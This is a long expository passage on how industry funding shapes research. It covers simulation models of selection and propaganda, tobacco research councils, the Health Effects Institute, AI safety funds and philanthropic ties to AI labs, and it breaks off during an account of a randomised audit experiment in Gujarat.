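The simulated researchers are more gullible than real ones. They accept each other's results without question, and newcomers copy productive researchers rather than accurate ones. Real researchers sometimes test a method against the outcome that matters, as cardiologists eventually did. The simulation therefore shows that selection can mislead a field of honest researchers, but not how often this happens.

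Researchers who take industry money are usually advised to secure the freedom to publish, protect whistle-blowers, find several funders and accept outside oversight. Holman and Bruner don't object to this advice, but point out that a field could follow all of it perfectly and still suffer from industrial selection. Guaranteeing the right to publish in a partnership agreement does little good if the company chose the partner because it expected to like what the partner would publish.

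### Circulating the convenient results

A company can also influence what outsiders hear about research without changing the research itself. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this on the tobacco industry, which in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet highlighting favourable research. In the simulation, scientists test a new option that succeeds slightly more than 50% of the time. Policy makers start out sceptical of it and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policy makers only those that, by chance, make the new option look worse than the old one.

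Smaller studies give the propagandist more misleading results to use. If the new option succeeds 55% of the time and each study has 10 observations, about 26% of studies will show fewer than five successes and so point the wrong way. With 100 observations per study, the figure is about 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%.

On average, a policy maker's confidence in the truth changes like this in each round:

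new confidence = old confidence × S × P

S, the effect of hearing from scientists, is always above 1, and P, the effect of the propagandist, is always below 1. If S × P is less than 1, policy makers drift towards the false view while the scientists converge on the true one. In many of the simulations, policy makers became nearly certain of something the scientists knew to be wrong, although every study they had seen was genuine.

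In Weatherall and colleagues' model, policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists. Adding scientists to the field did not help if policy makers still listened to the same number, because a bigger field gave the propagandist more misleading chance results to forward. Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a propagandist who runs honest studies and hides the unwelcome ones. This propagandist did best by making each study as small as possible. A thousand studies of one observation each would yield about 450 that count against the new option, whereas one study of a thousand observations would almost certainly get the right answer. Forwarding other scientists' misleading results often worked even better, and it costs less and is harder to detect.

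The simulated policy makers never discount a source they have reason to distrust, although real ones sometimes do. In the first version, they could also count a study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but did not change the pattern. Weatherall and colleagues accept that a simulation cannot prove what happened with tobacco, so they rely on historians' work with the industry's documents. They also expect selection and forwarding to reinforce each other, since funding the right labs produces more results worth forwarding.

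### Paying for research on other causes

When the evidence against a product is too strong to dispute, a company can fund sound research on other causes of the same harm. O'Connor and Freeborn call this industrial distraction in their 2025 paper of the same name. Their leading example is Coca-Cola, which funded and publicised research on exercise and weight. Some of the funding went to the Global Energy Balance Network, a group that promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight. Critics did not accuse the scientists of fraud or poor work. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, but research on it also draws attention away from sugary drinks.

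O'Connor and Freeborn use invented probabilities to show why this works on a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone thinks it 60% likely that sugary drinks are driving up obesity and 40% likely that inactivity is. Obesity has a 10% chance of rising if neither is a cause, 80% if one is, and 90% if both are. After learning that obesity has risen, this person should raise their estimate for sugary drinks from 60% to 77%. If research that contains no evidence about drinks then establishes that inactivity is a cause, the estimate for drinks should fall to 63%, because the rise now has another explanation.

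Given what this person now knows, 63% is the right answer. The person goes wrong only if the evidence is uneven because research on inactivity gets plenty of money and research on sugar gets little. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) cites a survey that shows some sign of this imbalance. Of the research projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% looked at physical activity and 10% at highly processed food.

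Technology companies can attribute problems to their users instead of their products. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe a Facebook study which argued that users' choices contributed more to polarisation than the company's algorithm did. They also note that Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on labels and "nudges" to stop people sharing falsehoods. Such work may be useful and correct, but it leaves out the platform's design. The July 2026 essay *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* suggests that companies may fund research on whether AI could end humanity partly because such research makes the technology look powerful enough to change world history. The essay offers no evidence of this motive.

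### A count of ties in social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest measurement of company ties in a neighbouring field. It covers 295 papers on social media by 1,210 authors, published in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four of their sister journals. The researchers searched public records for ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and checked funding and employment by hand. They counted a tie as "disclosable" if an author had taken a company's money, worked for it or collaborated with its employees within the journal's period for declaring interests, which is three to five years.

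| What they looked for | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| Any tie a reader could identify in the article | 20% |
| A disclosable tie in public records | 49% |

So readers could see fewer than half of the ties. Of the 227 papers whose authors expressly declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

Only 21% of individual authors had a tie of any kind to a company. To measure concentration, the researchers counted one "company-year" for each year in which a company funded or collaborated with an author. The top tenth of authors held 79% of the total, about ten company-years each, and one author had 33. Some concentration was inevitable because about four in five authors had no ties, but these are long relationships. Ties were also more common among prominent authors. Those with three or more papers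 in the collection were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did.

Prominent authors also edit and review other people's work. Of the 80 academics who edited papers in the collection, 34% had a disclosable company tie, and those editors handled about a third of the papers with academic editors. None of their ties appeared in the published articles. Editors with company ties handled papers by their own recent co-authors in 11% of cases, and the researchers found no editor without ties who did so. Of the few reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30% had recent ties.

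Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five had no company ties among its authors, editors and reviewers. This is the least certain of their figures, because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 named ones. The definition of a tie is also broad. An author who once wrote a paper with a Microsoft employee counts as tied even when writing about X, and collaboration was the most common kind of tie. But public records miss many ties. When the researchers compared them with editors' CVs, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The count is best read as a measure of contact with companies, not of influence, and it is probably an underestimate.

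The papers' topics bear more directly on the question of influence. The researchers sorted the papers into five clusters by the sources each paper cited. Company ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation, much of which consisted of experiments with false headlines. They were unusually rare in work on how platforms' networks behave, and close to the average in the other three clusters, on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. The misinformation cluster had nearly twice as many papers as the platform cluster but half as many citations per paper, so academic interest alone doesn't obviously explain its size.

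This pattern is consistent with companies funding research on users in preference to research on design. But the study cannot establish whether companies changed researchers' topics or chose people already working on those topics, or whether researchers' prominence attracted company support or resulted from it. It also compared only broad topics, so it does not show whether authors with company ties reached conclusions more favorable to companies. The research team has not released its data because the records identify individuals, so others cannot easily check the coding.

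### The older count for AI ethics

People still quote a figure of 58% for the share of AI ethics academics with technology company funding. It comes from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which examined computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Forty-nine of them had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between 2015 and April 2020. Abdalla and Abdalla could establish funding sources for 33 of the 49, and 19 of those 33 (58%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point in their careers. The share among all 49 would be 39% if none of the other 16 had such funding and 71% if all of them did.

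The comparison groups get less attention. At the same universities, 52% of all computer science faculty with known funding had taken this money, as had 58% of those working on AI, the same share as for ethics. People who wrote about the ethics of AI in leading computer science departments were therefore funded much like their colleagues, so the count is no evidence that companies were singling out ethicists. It also covers four rich universities before chatbots became a mass product, and is a poor guide to AI ethics or safety research in 2026.

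The ties have probably spread beyond computer science since then. The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor told *Science* that connections between industry and philosophy had grown greatly in five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). That is one person's impression, and O'Connor was campaigning on the subject.

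### Whether company money balances a critical field

O'Connor and Callender (2026) explain in *Time for Philosophy’s COI Policies to Grow Up* that the campaign was an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose industry ties. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* is a reply to it. Its author, who is enthusiastic about AI but takes no money from the industry, supports disclosure but doubts that the industry is skewing the field. The author argues that most academic work on AI ethics is hostile to AI, partly because of career incentives. Journals are more likely to accept a paper that criticises the technology, and grants go to people who can describe an ethical problem that needs study. Chatbots have also made academics' jobs harder. On this view, a few company-funded enthusiasts would make the literature more balanced.

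Holman and Bruner's simulation doesn't rule this out. Journals and grant committees can bias a field by rewarding some methods over others, just as companies can. Whether two biases cancel out depends on their sizes. In the example of the 100 labs, we can treat the original 40% as the fair figure. If journals accept every paper reporting harm but only half of the rest, 57% of published papers report harm without company money and 42% with it, so the money nearly restores the balance. If journals instead accept 80% of the papers that find no harm, the share is 45% without company money and 31% with it, so the money moves the share further from 40%.

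Nobody has measured the two biases in AI ethics well enough to know which case is closer. The essay's main evidence is that most papers are negative, but it concedes that this could also be because AI does a lot of harm. A company also has no reason to stop paying once the literature is balanced.

The objection is even weaker when the problem is a neglected question. O'Connor and Freeborn mention that the sugar industry once funded research on fat and heart disease while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar. Those efforts might have balanced each other, since each side paid for evidence against the other's products. But in AI, many papers criticising surveillance do not make up for missing research on a different question, such as how a chatbot's design affects lonely users. The models also fit philosophy only loosely, because they assume countable results and a right answer that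 more data would reveal.

Much of the case about technology companies also comes from a small group of researchers. O'Connor is an author of the forwarding model, the distraction paper, both Bak-Coleman papers and the open letter. These works support one another, but they don't independently confirm one another.

### Safeguards against selection

Since the damage comes from companies choosing which scientists to fund, the obvious remedy is to have someone else choose. O'Connor and Freeborn propose public bodies that would take industry money for a research area and give it to the scientists best placed to serve the public interest. Funds that operate at arm's length from their donors already try to do something similar.

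Outside selection can backfire, however, if the selectors reward past output. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their simulation that supported anyone running more than 75 trials per round. A researcher who could run 60 trials alone but 80 with company money would therefore qualify for public money too. This amplified the company's choices and made the field less reliable. The public funder made the field considerably more reliable when it ignored company-funded trials. The danger is not just theoretical, since many of the company-funded cardiologists also held US government grants.

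Ignoring company-funded work may be unpopular, as Holman and Bruner admit, and a funder would first have to know which work that is. If social media research is typical, the funder would find fewer than half of the ties disclosed in the articles themselves. O'Connor and Freeborn mention another option, awarding some grants by lottery. Those grants would not depend on past output, and no one would have to trace who funded the earlier work. The lottery would need to limit entries per lab, or the best-funded labs would submit more.

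Open calls help less than they appear to. They let in applicants the company would never have thought of, and a published list of winners lets outsiders see whom it favours. But if company staff pick the winners, they can choose just as they would in private. Much of the money may not go through open calls, since few of the years in which the editors received funding appeared in published acknowledgements or public lists of awards.

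None of these measures guarantees that anyone will study the questions a company wants to avoid. A funder outside the company has to set aside money for those questions, such as whether a product's design causes harm that its maker attributes to users. Weatherall and colleagues also propose that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones and give researchers credit for null results, so that companies have fewer chance findings to circulate.

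## Funds that stand between the company and the researcher

An arm's-length fund takes company money but decides who receives it and for what without the company's involvement. This should prevent industrial selection and free researchers from having to please the company or deal with it. But the tobacco industry created funds in which eminent scientists reviewed the applications, and it used those funds for decades to spread doubt about the dangers of smoking. Vehicle makers have helped pay for an outwardly similar body since 1980, and it confirmed some of the main evidence that air pollution shortens lives.

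### The Council for Tobacco Research

US tobacco companies set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1954, soon after a scientific paper linked smoking to cancer. They told the public it would fund independent research into whether the link was real. According to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson later showed that the council's purpose was public relations. A public relations firm ran the council for its first few years.

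The Council's ordinary grants looked respectable. *Science*'s *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) reports that the Council gave 1,038 researchers more than $243 million between 1954 and 1994. Five tobacco companies supplied most of the money, in proportion to their revenues. A board of prominent scientists normally reviewed the applications, and the Council promised grantees complete scientific freedom and encouraged them to publish. The few board members who returned the magazine's calls said the companies had never interfered, and grantees mostly said the same.

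They were probably telling the truth. Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues (1991), in *What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe*, surveyed scientists who held Council grants. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reported that 93% of them strongly believed that smoking causes most deaths from lung cancer. The money may have influenced them in other ways, but it had not persuaded most of them that cigarettes were safe.

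The companies benefited anyway, partly because most grants went to basic biology, such as how cells regulate their genes, which was unlikely to produce direct evidence against cigarettes. The companies could also cite the recipients. In 1994 the Council's president, James Glenn, told Congress that nobody had shown smoking in itself causes disease, and mentioned three grantees who had won Nobel Prizes. One of them, Baruj Benacerraf, replied that the Council had supported members of his department and that there was no evidence it had ever paid him. A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital concluded that the Council had exploited its researchers' reputations "without interfering directly" in their work, and the hospital barred its staff from taking the Council's money.

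The scientists on the Council's board could have contradicted the companies in public, but Warner (1991), in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, points out that they never did. Such silence is a form of capture, and it can happen even if every grant goes to a good scientist doing honest work.

Between 1966 and 1991, the Council also spent about $18 million on 139 "special projects" that tobacco companies and their lawyers selected without the usual review. In a 1978 memo, a Brown & Williamson lawyer wrote that some of these projects were meant to find scientists who could testify for the industry in lawsuits or before legislators. In 1992, federal judge H. Lee Sarokin observed that the Council's ordinary grants mostly avoided the health effects of smoking, while the special projects dealt with them directly. He concluded that the companies ran the sensitive work through lawyers because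 they hoped legal privilege would let them hide bad results.

The epidemiologist Theodor Sterling received the most special project money, $5.8 million for his research. Sterling told *Science* that the work was entirely independent and that until recently he had "no idea" lawyers were involved. If so, the intermediary had hidden the sponsor's role from the researcher as well as from the public.

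### One fund, two ways of choosing

In 1988 Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, as evidence accumulated that passive smoking is harmful. A board of scientists reviewed some of the Center's grants, and a board of tobacco executives awarded the others directly. Barnes and Bero's *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996) compared the two kinds of grant.

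From 1989 to 1993 the Center awarded $11.2 million to peer-reviewed projects and $4.0 million, about a quarter of the total, to projects its executives chose. Of the peer-reviewed projects, 70% studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the projects the executives chose were about tobacco smoke. Those projects were also more likely to support the industry's position, and the industry more often used them to argue against limits on smoking in public places.

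The comparison is valuable because both streams had the same donors and administration, so differences between funders cannot explain the result. But the streams also covered different topics. A study of another pollutant can hardly conclude that second-hand smoke is harmless, so part of the difference in conclusions comes from the choice of topic. Measuring the rest would require comparing only the tobacco smoke projects. The distinction probably did not matter much to the companies, since the executives' stream also let them choose the questions.

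Most of the executives' projects measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its effects on their health. Bero suggests that the industry wanted data to support its claim that bystanders inhale too little smoke to be harmed. Six Center-funded scientists testified at government hearings, and all of their statements supported the industry. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in a Center study of ventilation, which had concluded that indoor air could stay clean with moderate smoking.

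Barnes and Bero suggest that the peer-reviewed stream served the companies differently, by giving the Center credibility and drawing attention to other sources of bad air. The Center changed its mission statement to suit this in 1992, deleting tobacco smoke from the original list of subjects to study.

Both tobacco bodies closed under the 1998 settlement between US states and the cigarette companies. Two years later Philip Morris started a new research programme with a similar structure, including an anonymous internal committee that approved grants. Three of the programme's six scientific advisers had worked with the Center.

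### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) also takes industry money, has committees of respected scientists and funds university researchers. It began in a dispute between US vehicle makers and their regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A 1977 law required manufacturers to test the health effects of exhaust. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), written while Greenbaum was HEI's president, describes what the two sides were producing as "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the EPA and the manufacturers agreed to share the cost of a separate body whose results both would trust.

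The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must both accept the members of the Health Effects Institute's (HEI's) board. The board then appoints two committees without consulting the sponsors. A research committee, which may not include anyone employed by the EPA or the main industry sponsors, holds open competitions and selects the studies. A separate review committee, which takes no part in the studies, examines each final report and publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. Sponsors do influence the general topics, because HEI consults them, along with scientists and environmental groups, when it renews its research plan every five years.

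HEI publishes every result, whether or not it finds harm, and researchers may publish in journals without asking permission. HEI takes no position on policy, but it writes to regulators and industry groups that quote a study misleadingly to correct the record, as Greenbaum explained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023). By contrast, when Gary Friedman, a Council for Tobacco Research grantee, published evidence in 1979 that smokers had more heart disease than other people, the Council issued a press release stressing that the study had not suggested cause and effect. Friedman called the release inappropriate for a supposedly unbiased funder.

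HEI's most important test came in the late 1990s. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking and other risks, the death rate in the most polluted city was 1.26 times that in the least polluted (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.47). The EPA based air quality standards it set in 1997 on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society. Industry groups and some members of Congress questioned whether the studies were reliable, and HEI agreed to check them.

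The original researchers gave HEI's team full access to their data. In *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, Krewski, Burnett and colleagues began by auditing a sample of the original records and recalculating the published figures. They then tried other statistical models to see whether the link between pollution and deaths depended on the original researchers' choices. The reanalysis, which vehicle makers helped to pay for and HEI published in 2000, upheld the original findings and strengthened the case for regulating those companies.

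The EPA had also paid, and a sceptic could argue that it wanted this result. But HEI's ozone study was less convenient for a regulator seeking reasons to limit ozone. The researchers exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone at ordinary and higher levels, and found few effects on the heart and circulation, although they confirmed that ozone affects breathing. The two examples show that HEI can publish findings unwelcome to either side, but Greenbaum chose both, so they don't show how often it does.

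### HEI's money in 2025 and 2026

HEI describes its funding as "typically" balanced between the EPA and the vehicle industry, on a page titled *HEI Sponsors*. Recently it has been less so. HEI's annual report for 2025 gives these figures for years ending in June:

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the main air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
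| EPA contracts for research on energy | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |

If all the industry money went to the main programme, the EPA's share of that programme's funding fell from 45% to 30%. The agency still supplied 56% of HEI's total revenue in 2025, counting the energy contracts, which mostly concern pollution from oil and gas production. But money for those contracts cannot make up for a shortage in vehicle research, so the EPA and industry no longer evenly split the funding for the work that mattered most to the vehicle makers.

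In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a new grant of $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes US government records. The grant averages $3 million a year until August 2030. If industry payments stay at the 2025 level, the agency will cover about 36% of the main programme, a larger share than in 2025 but still well short of half.

The grant record also lists the EPA goals the grant is meant to serve, which include restoring "American energy dominance" and bringing back car industry jobs. A government sponsor balances an industry sponsor only while the two want different things, which can change with the government. HEI's rules about who selects and reviews studies are a more durable protection because they do not depend on the EPA's current policy.

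HEI has little in reserve if a sponsor leaves suddenly. In June 2025 it had $2.1 million that donors had not tied to particular uses, enough for about seven weeks of spending. But it has many industry sponsors, so one manufacturer could not do much damage by leaving unless it persuaded the others to follow. The 2025 report lists 19 vehicle and engine makers. If they supplied all the industry money, the average contribution was about $280,000, or 2% of revenue.

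### A single donor, and a compulsory levy

Philip Morris International set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017 and promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation was legally separate, with its own board, and said that its rules kept the company out of its research decisions. The long commitment should also have made its funding more secure. Yet the World Health Organization advised governments not to work with the foundation, and Philip Morris International later cut its annual funding sharply.

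The company remained the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's only source of money for years, according to *Influencing Science Case Studies*, a Tobacco Tactics page from a University of Bath group that monitors the industry. The group concluded that the foundation worked as a scientific lobby for tobacco interests. The group opposes the industry, so its judgement is not neutral, but some of the evidence is easy to check. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* found that several literature reviews paid for by the foundation relied on industry-funded studies without disclosing that funding. One review of e-cigarettes and breathing emphasised the products' possible benefits, and readers had to look up the cited papers to discover that tobacco companies had funded some of its evidence. Including industry-funded studies was reasonable because much of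 the research on newer nicotine products has such funding, but the reviews should have disclosed who paid for them.

The foundation ended the arrangement in 2023 with a final payment of $122.5 million from the company. In 2024 it renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking and said it would take no more tobacco industry money. After a final lump sum, the donor can no longer threaten to withhold the next payment, but it still chose whom to entrust with the money, and everything the organisation spends from that sum still came from one cigarette company.

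Since April 2025, a compulsory levy has set how much gambling companies in Britain pay towards research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm. Before then, companies had to contribute something each year but chose the amount, and some gave token sums. Much of the money went to the charity GambleAware, which said the industry had no say in its work but still campaigned for a compulsory levy. The levy is between 0.1% and 1.1% of what an operator keeps after paying out winnings, and most online operators pay the top rate. Half of the money goes to treatment through the health service, 30% to prevention, and 20% to research through UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder.

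An online operator that keeps £100 million of what its customers bet therefore owes £1.1 million, whatever the previous year's research found. It cannot pay less to punish an unwelcome study, or send the money to a friendlier charity. The government had expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year, which would give research about £20 million. The research budget still shrinks if people gamble less, but this puts much weaker pressure on researchers than a company deciding on a particular grant, and the government could remove it by making up any shortfall.

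### Which features separate these bodies

| Body | Who paid | Was payment compulsory? | Who appointed the governing board | Who chose research projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | Mainly five tobacco companies | No | The companies | Scientists, with company lawyers choosing special projects |
| Center for Indoor Air Research | Three tobacco companies, later four | No | The companies | Scientists, with executives choosing special projects |
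| Health Effects Institute | The EPA and 19 vehicle and engine makers | No | EPA and industry had to agree | A research committee with no staff of the main sponsors |
| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | One tobacco company | No, but it made a 12-year pledge | The foundation itself | The foundation itself |
| British gambling levy | Licensed gambling operators | Yes | Not applicable, as government distributes the money | A public research funder |

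Having several funders does not by itself make a body independent. The Council had five, but all sold cigarettes, and none would have welcomed proof that cigarettes kill. HEI's vehicle makers also share an interest, so having many of them protects HEI mainly against one leaving. The EPA, which funds HEI too, may welcome findings that the vehicle makers dislike.

Peer review by good scientists is not enough either. Both tobacco bodies had it for most of their money, and it seems to have worked as the scientists described, but the companies kept a way around it for the projects most useful to them. The Council's special projects cost about 7% as much as its total grants to 1994. Anyone judging a fund should therefore ask whether the review covers all its grants, because even a small exception can matter a great deal.

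A long commitment protects a fund from sudden cuts, but the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World had one and still struggled to persuade people of its independence. Compulsory payment removes the threat of cuts altogether if the government sets the amount by formula. HEI has managed without compulsory payment for more than 45 years, probably because each of its two sponsors needed research the other would accept. The tobacco companies didn't need research that others would accept, because continuing doubt was enough for them.

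These five bodies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each feature contributes to independence. The evidence is strongest for control over project selection, because the Center for Indoor Air Research varied who selected projects while its donors stayed the same. HEI's record makes it plausible that joint control of the board also helps, but HEI is only one successful case.

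### Two funds for AI safety research

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund started with more than $10 million, including contributions from several philanthropists. Its main purpose was to support new ways of testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. The Forum appointed the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, to administer the fund with help from an advisory committee of outside experts, experts from AI companies and experienced grantmakers.

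That is better than each company choosing its own researchers. The companies compete, so a damaging finding about one firm's model may suit the others. But they share an interest in avoiding some conclusions, such as that their whole approach to testing is inadequate or that regulators should impose expensive rules on all of them. The fund had no sponsor in the position the EPA holds at HEI. Its advisory committee also had places for company experts, whereas HEI keeps its main sponsors' staff off the committee that selects studies. Company experts may know best which tests are technically feasible, but a fund could get their advice without giving them a role in its decisions.

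The size and purpose of the fund also matter. Each year, vehicle makers give HEI about half of what the AI Safety Fund had in total at its launch. A fund for testing dangerous abilities also leaves out questions that companies may prefer to avoid, such as whether chatbots make lonely users worse off. This is another case of industrial selection, here through the fund's stated purpose.

The Alignment Project is closer to HEI's model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as people intend. Its backers included public bodies in Britain and Canada, charities, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in 2026. Because a government institute leads the project, no single company can decide which scientists get the money or end the project by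 leaving.

Still, the British government is an imperfect counterweight. The AI Security Institute relies on developers to let it test unreleased models, so it has reason to stay on good terms with them. Companies also want much of this research to succeed, because customers prefer systems that do as they are told. A grant for a better way to control a model is therefore a weaker test of a fund's independence than HEI's reanalysis was. A better test would be whether a sponsor kept paying after a well-funded project concluded that the sponsor's main safety method does not work.

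Neither fund can compel companies to contribute. The gambling levy shows that a government can compel them without designing an institution from scratch. Kalkar and colleagues have proposed something similar to pay AI evaluators.

### Philanthropy with ties to a lab

Much AI safety research depends on philanthropists rather than companies for funding, but some of these philanthropists have investments or personal connections in the companies the research is about.

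The largest such funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through the foundation Good Ventures. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay in the newsletter *Inside the Black Box*, estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of the tracked total. This estimate may be unreliable, because the essay elsewhere gives the same $336 million as the organisation's total for all causes since 2011. That total cannot be right, since Coefficient Giving has given away billions of dollars.

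The essay's main concern about influence is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He had left Open Philanthropy by then, and the essay found no evidence that the job had affected any grants. Coefficient Giving has argued publicly that AI safety needs more funders. That is a fair reply to the complaint that it dominates the field, but it doesn't address how the organisation should handle grants to Anthropic's critics in the meantime.

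A dominant funder can influence a field even if it has no stake in any company. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety group that closed, complained of "effectively one big funder" whom everyone had to convince. Coefficient Giving had turned down the founder's request for $1 million, so the complaint comes from a disappointed applicant. But applicants who know that one organisation can decide their future have reason to guess at its preferences, regardless of what those preferences are.

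Short commitments make this worse. Tax filings for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. These figures may exaggerate the drop, because US nonprofits often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it. But Redwood's assets also fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. A researcher in that position may hesitate to offend a likely donor, even one who has never asked for anything.

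Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has a more direct financial tie. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, and led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, though it has also lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic may deserve its rank, and the lower scores suggest that SaferAI is willing to criticise it. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the ratings if someone without a stake in Anthropic paid for them.

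The amounts could soon become much larger. In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company would match those donations. Anthropic's shares began trading in November. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day. At that price, the founders' pledge is worth about $14 billion for every 1% of the company they own together. By comparison, Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in grants in all of 2026.

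The founders have not said who will receive the money, and it may go mostly to causes unrelated to AI. If a large part goes to AI safety, many of the people who judge Anthropic could depend on its founders for funding. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a single share held through the founders' joint company carries a majority of the vote on almost everything except board elections. Giving away shares would therefore not weaken their control, and they could keep running Anthropic while their charities funded its critics.

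A foundation that keeps donated Anthropic shares loses money if its grantees publish something that makes the share price fall. The OpenAI Foundation, which makes grants to nonprofits and owns a large stake in OpenAI, has the same conflict of interest. A foundation could avoid this conflict by selling donated shares on receipt. Its founders would still have chosen its first directors, unless they let someone else do so, as the vehicle makers did when they gave the EPA a say over HEI's board.

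Government involvement alone wouldn't guarantee this kind of balance. The US National Science Foundation runs a $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy, so researchers who seek public money there still have the field's largest private donor as a sponsor.

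## Who hires and pays the evaluator

A fund like the Health Effects Institute stops companies from choosing who studies their industry, but a company usually hires whoever evaluates its own product. Companies choose and pay their accountants, and AI developers choose and pay many of their evaluators. In 2009, economists and a pollution regulator in India replaced this arrangement at about half of a group of factories and left it in place at the rest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results, which are the most direct evidence available on what changes when the client no longer picks its assessor.

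### Why the client's choice matters

The crudest way to influence an assessor is to tie the fee to the result, for example by paying in full only if the product passes. A flat fee prevents that, but an assessor may still worry about not being rehired if the product fails.

A company can also shop around for a lenient assessor. Assessors known for leniency then win work from strict ones, so the market becomes more lenient even if no assessor lowers its standards. This resembles industrial selection, with assessors in place of scientists.

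The assessor's incentives can be written as a comparison. Let p be the chance that an unwelcome report loses the client, and V the profit from that client's future work. Let q be the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L what the assessor would then lose. Leniency pays if:

p × V > q × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that a client is worth $500,000 in future profit to an assessor, and an unwelcome report has a 50% chance of driving the client away. A false report has a 2% chance of being discovered, which would cost the assessor $2 million. An honest but unwelcome report then costs the assessor $250,000 on average, while a false one costs $40,000. Paying the assessor a flat fee changes neither number. Many assessors will be honest anyway, even though they lose money by it.

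Credit ratings are the best-known case. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could try another agency if the first didn't give them a top rating. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

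### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires a private audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator.

The system had strict formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify an auditor for inaccurate reports. Each team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

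Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. To find out how inaccurate the reports were, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat the measurements at the same places soon afterwards.

For airborne particles, the auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit and that 73% were just below it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings were within the limits, compared with about 56% of the engineers'.

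The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system, which ran for two years, while the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
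- The engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
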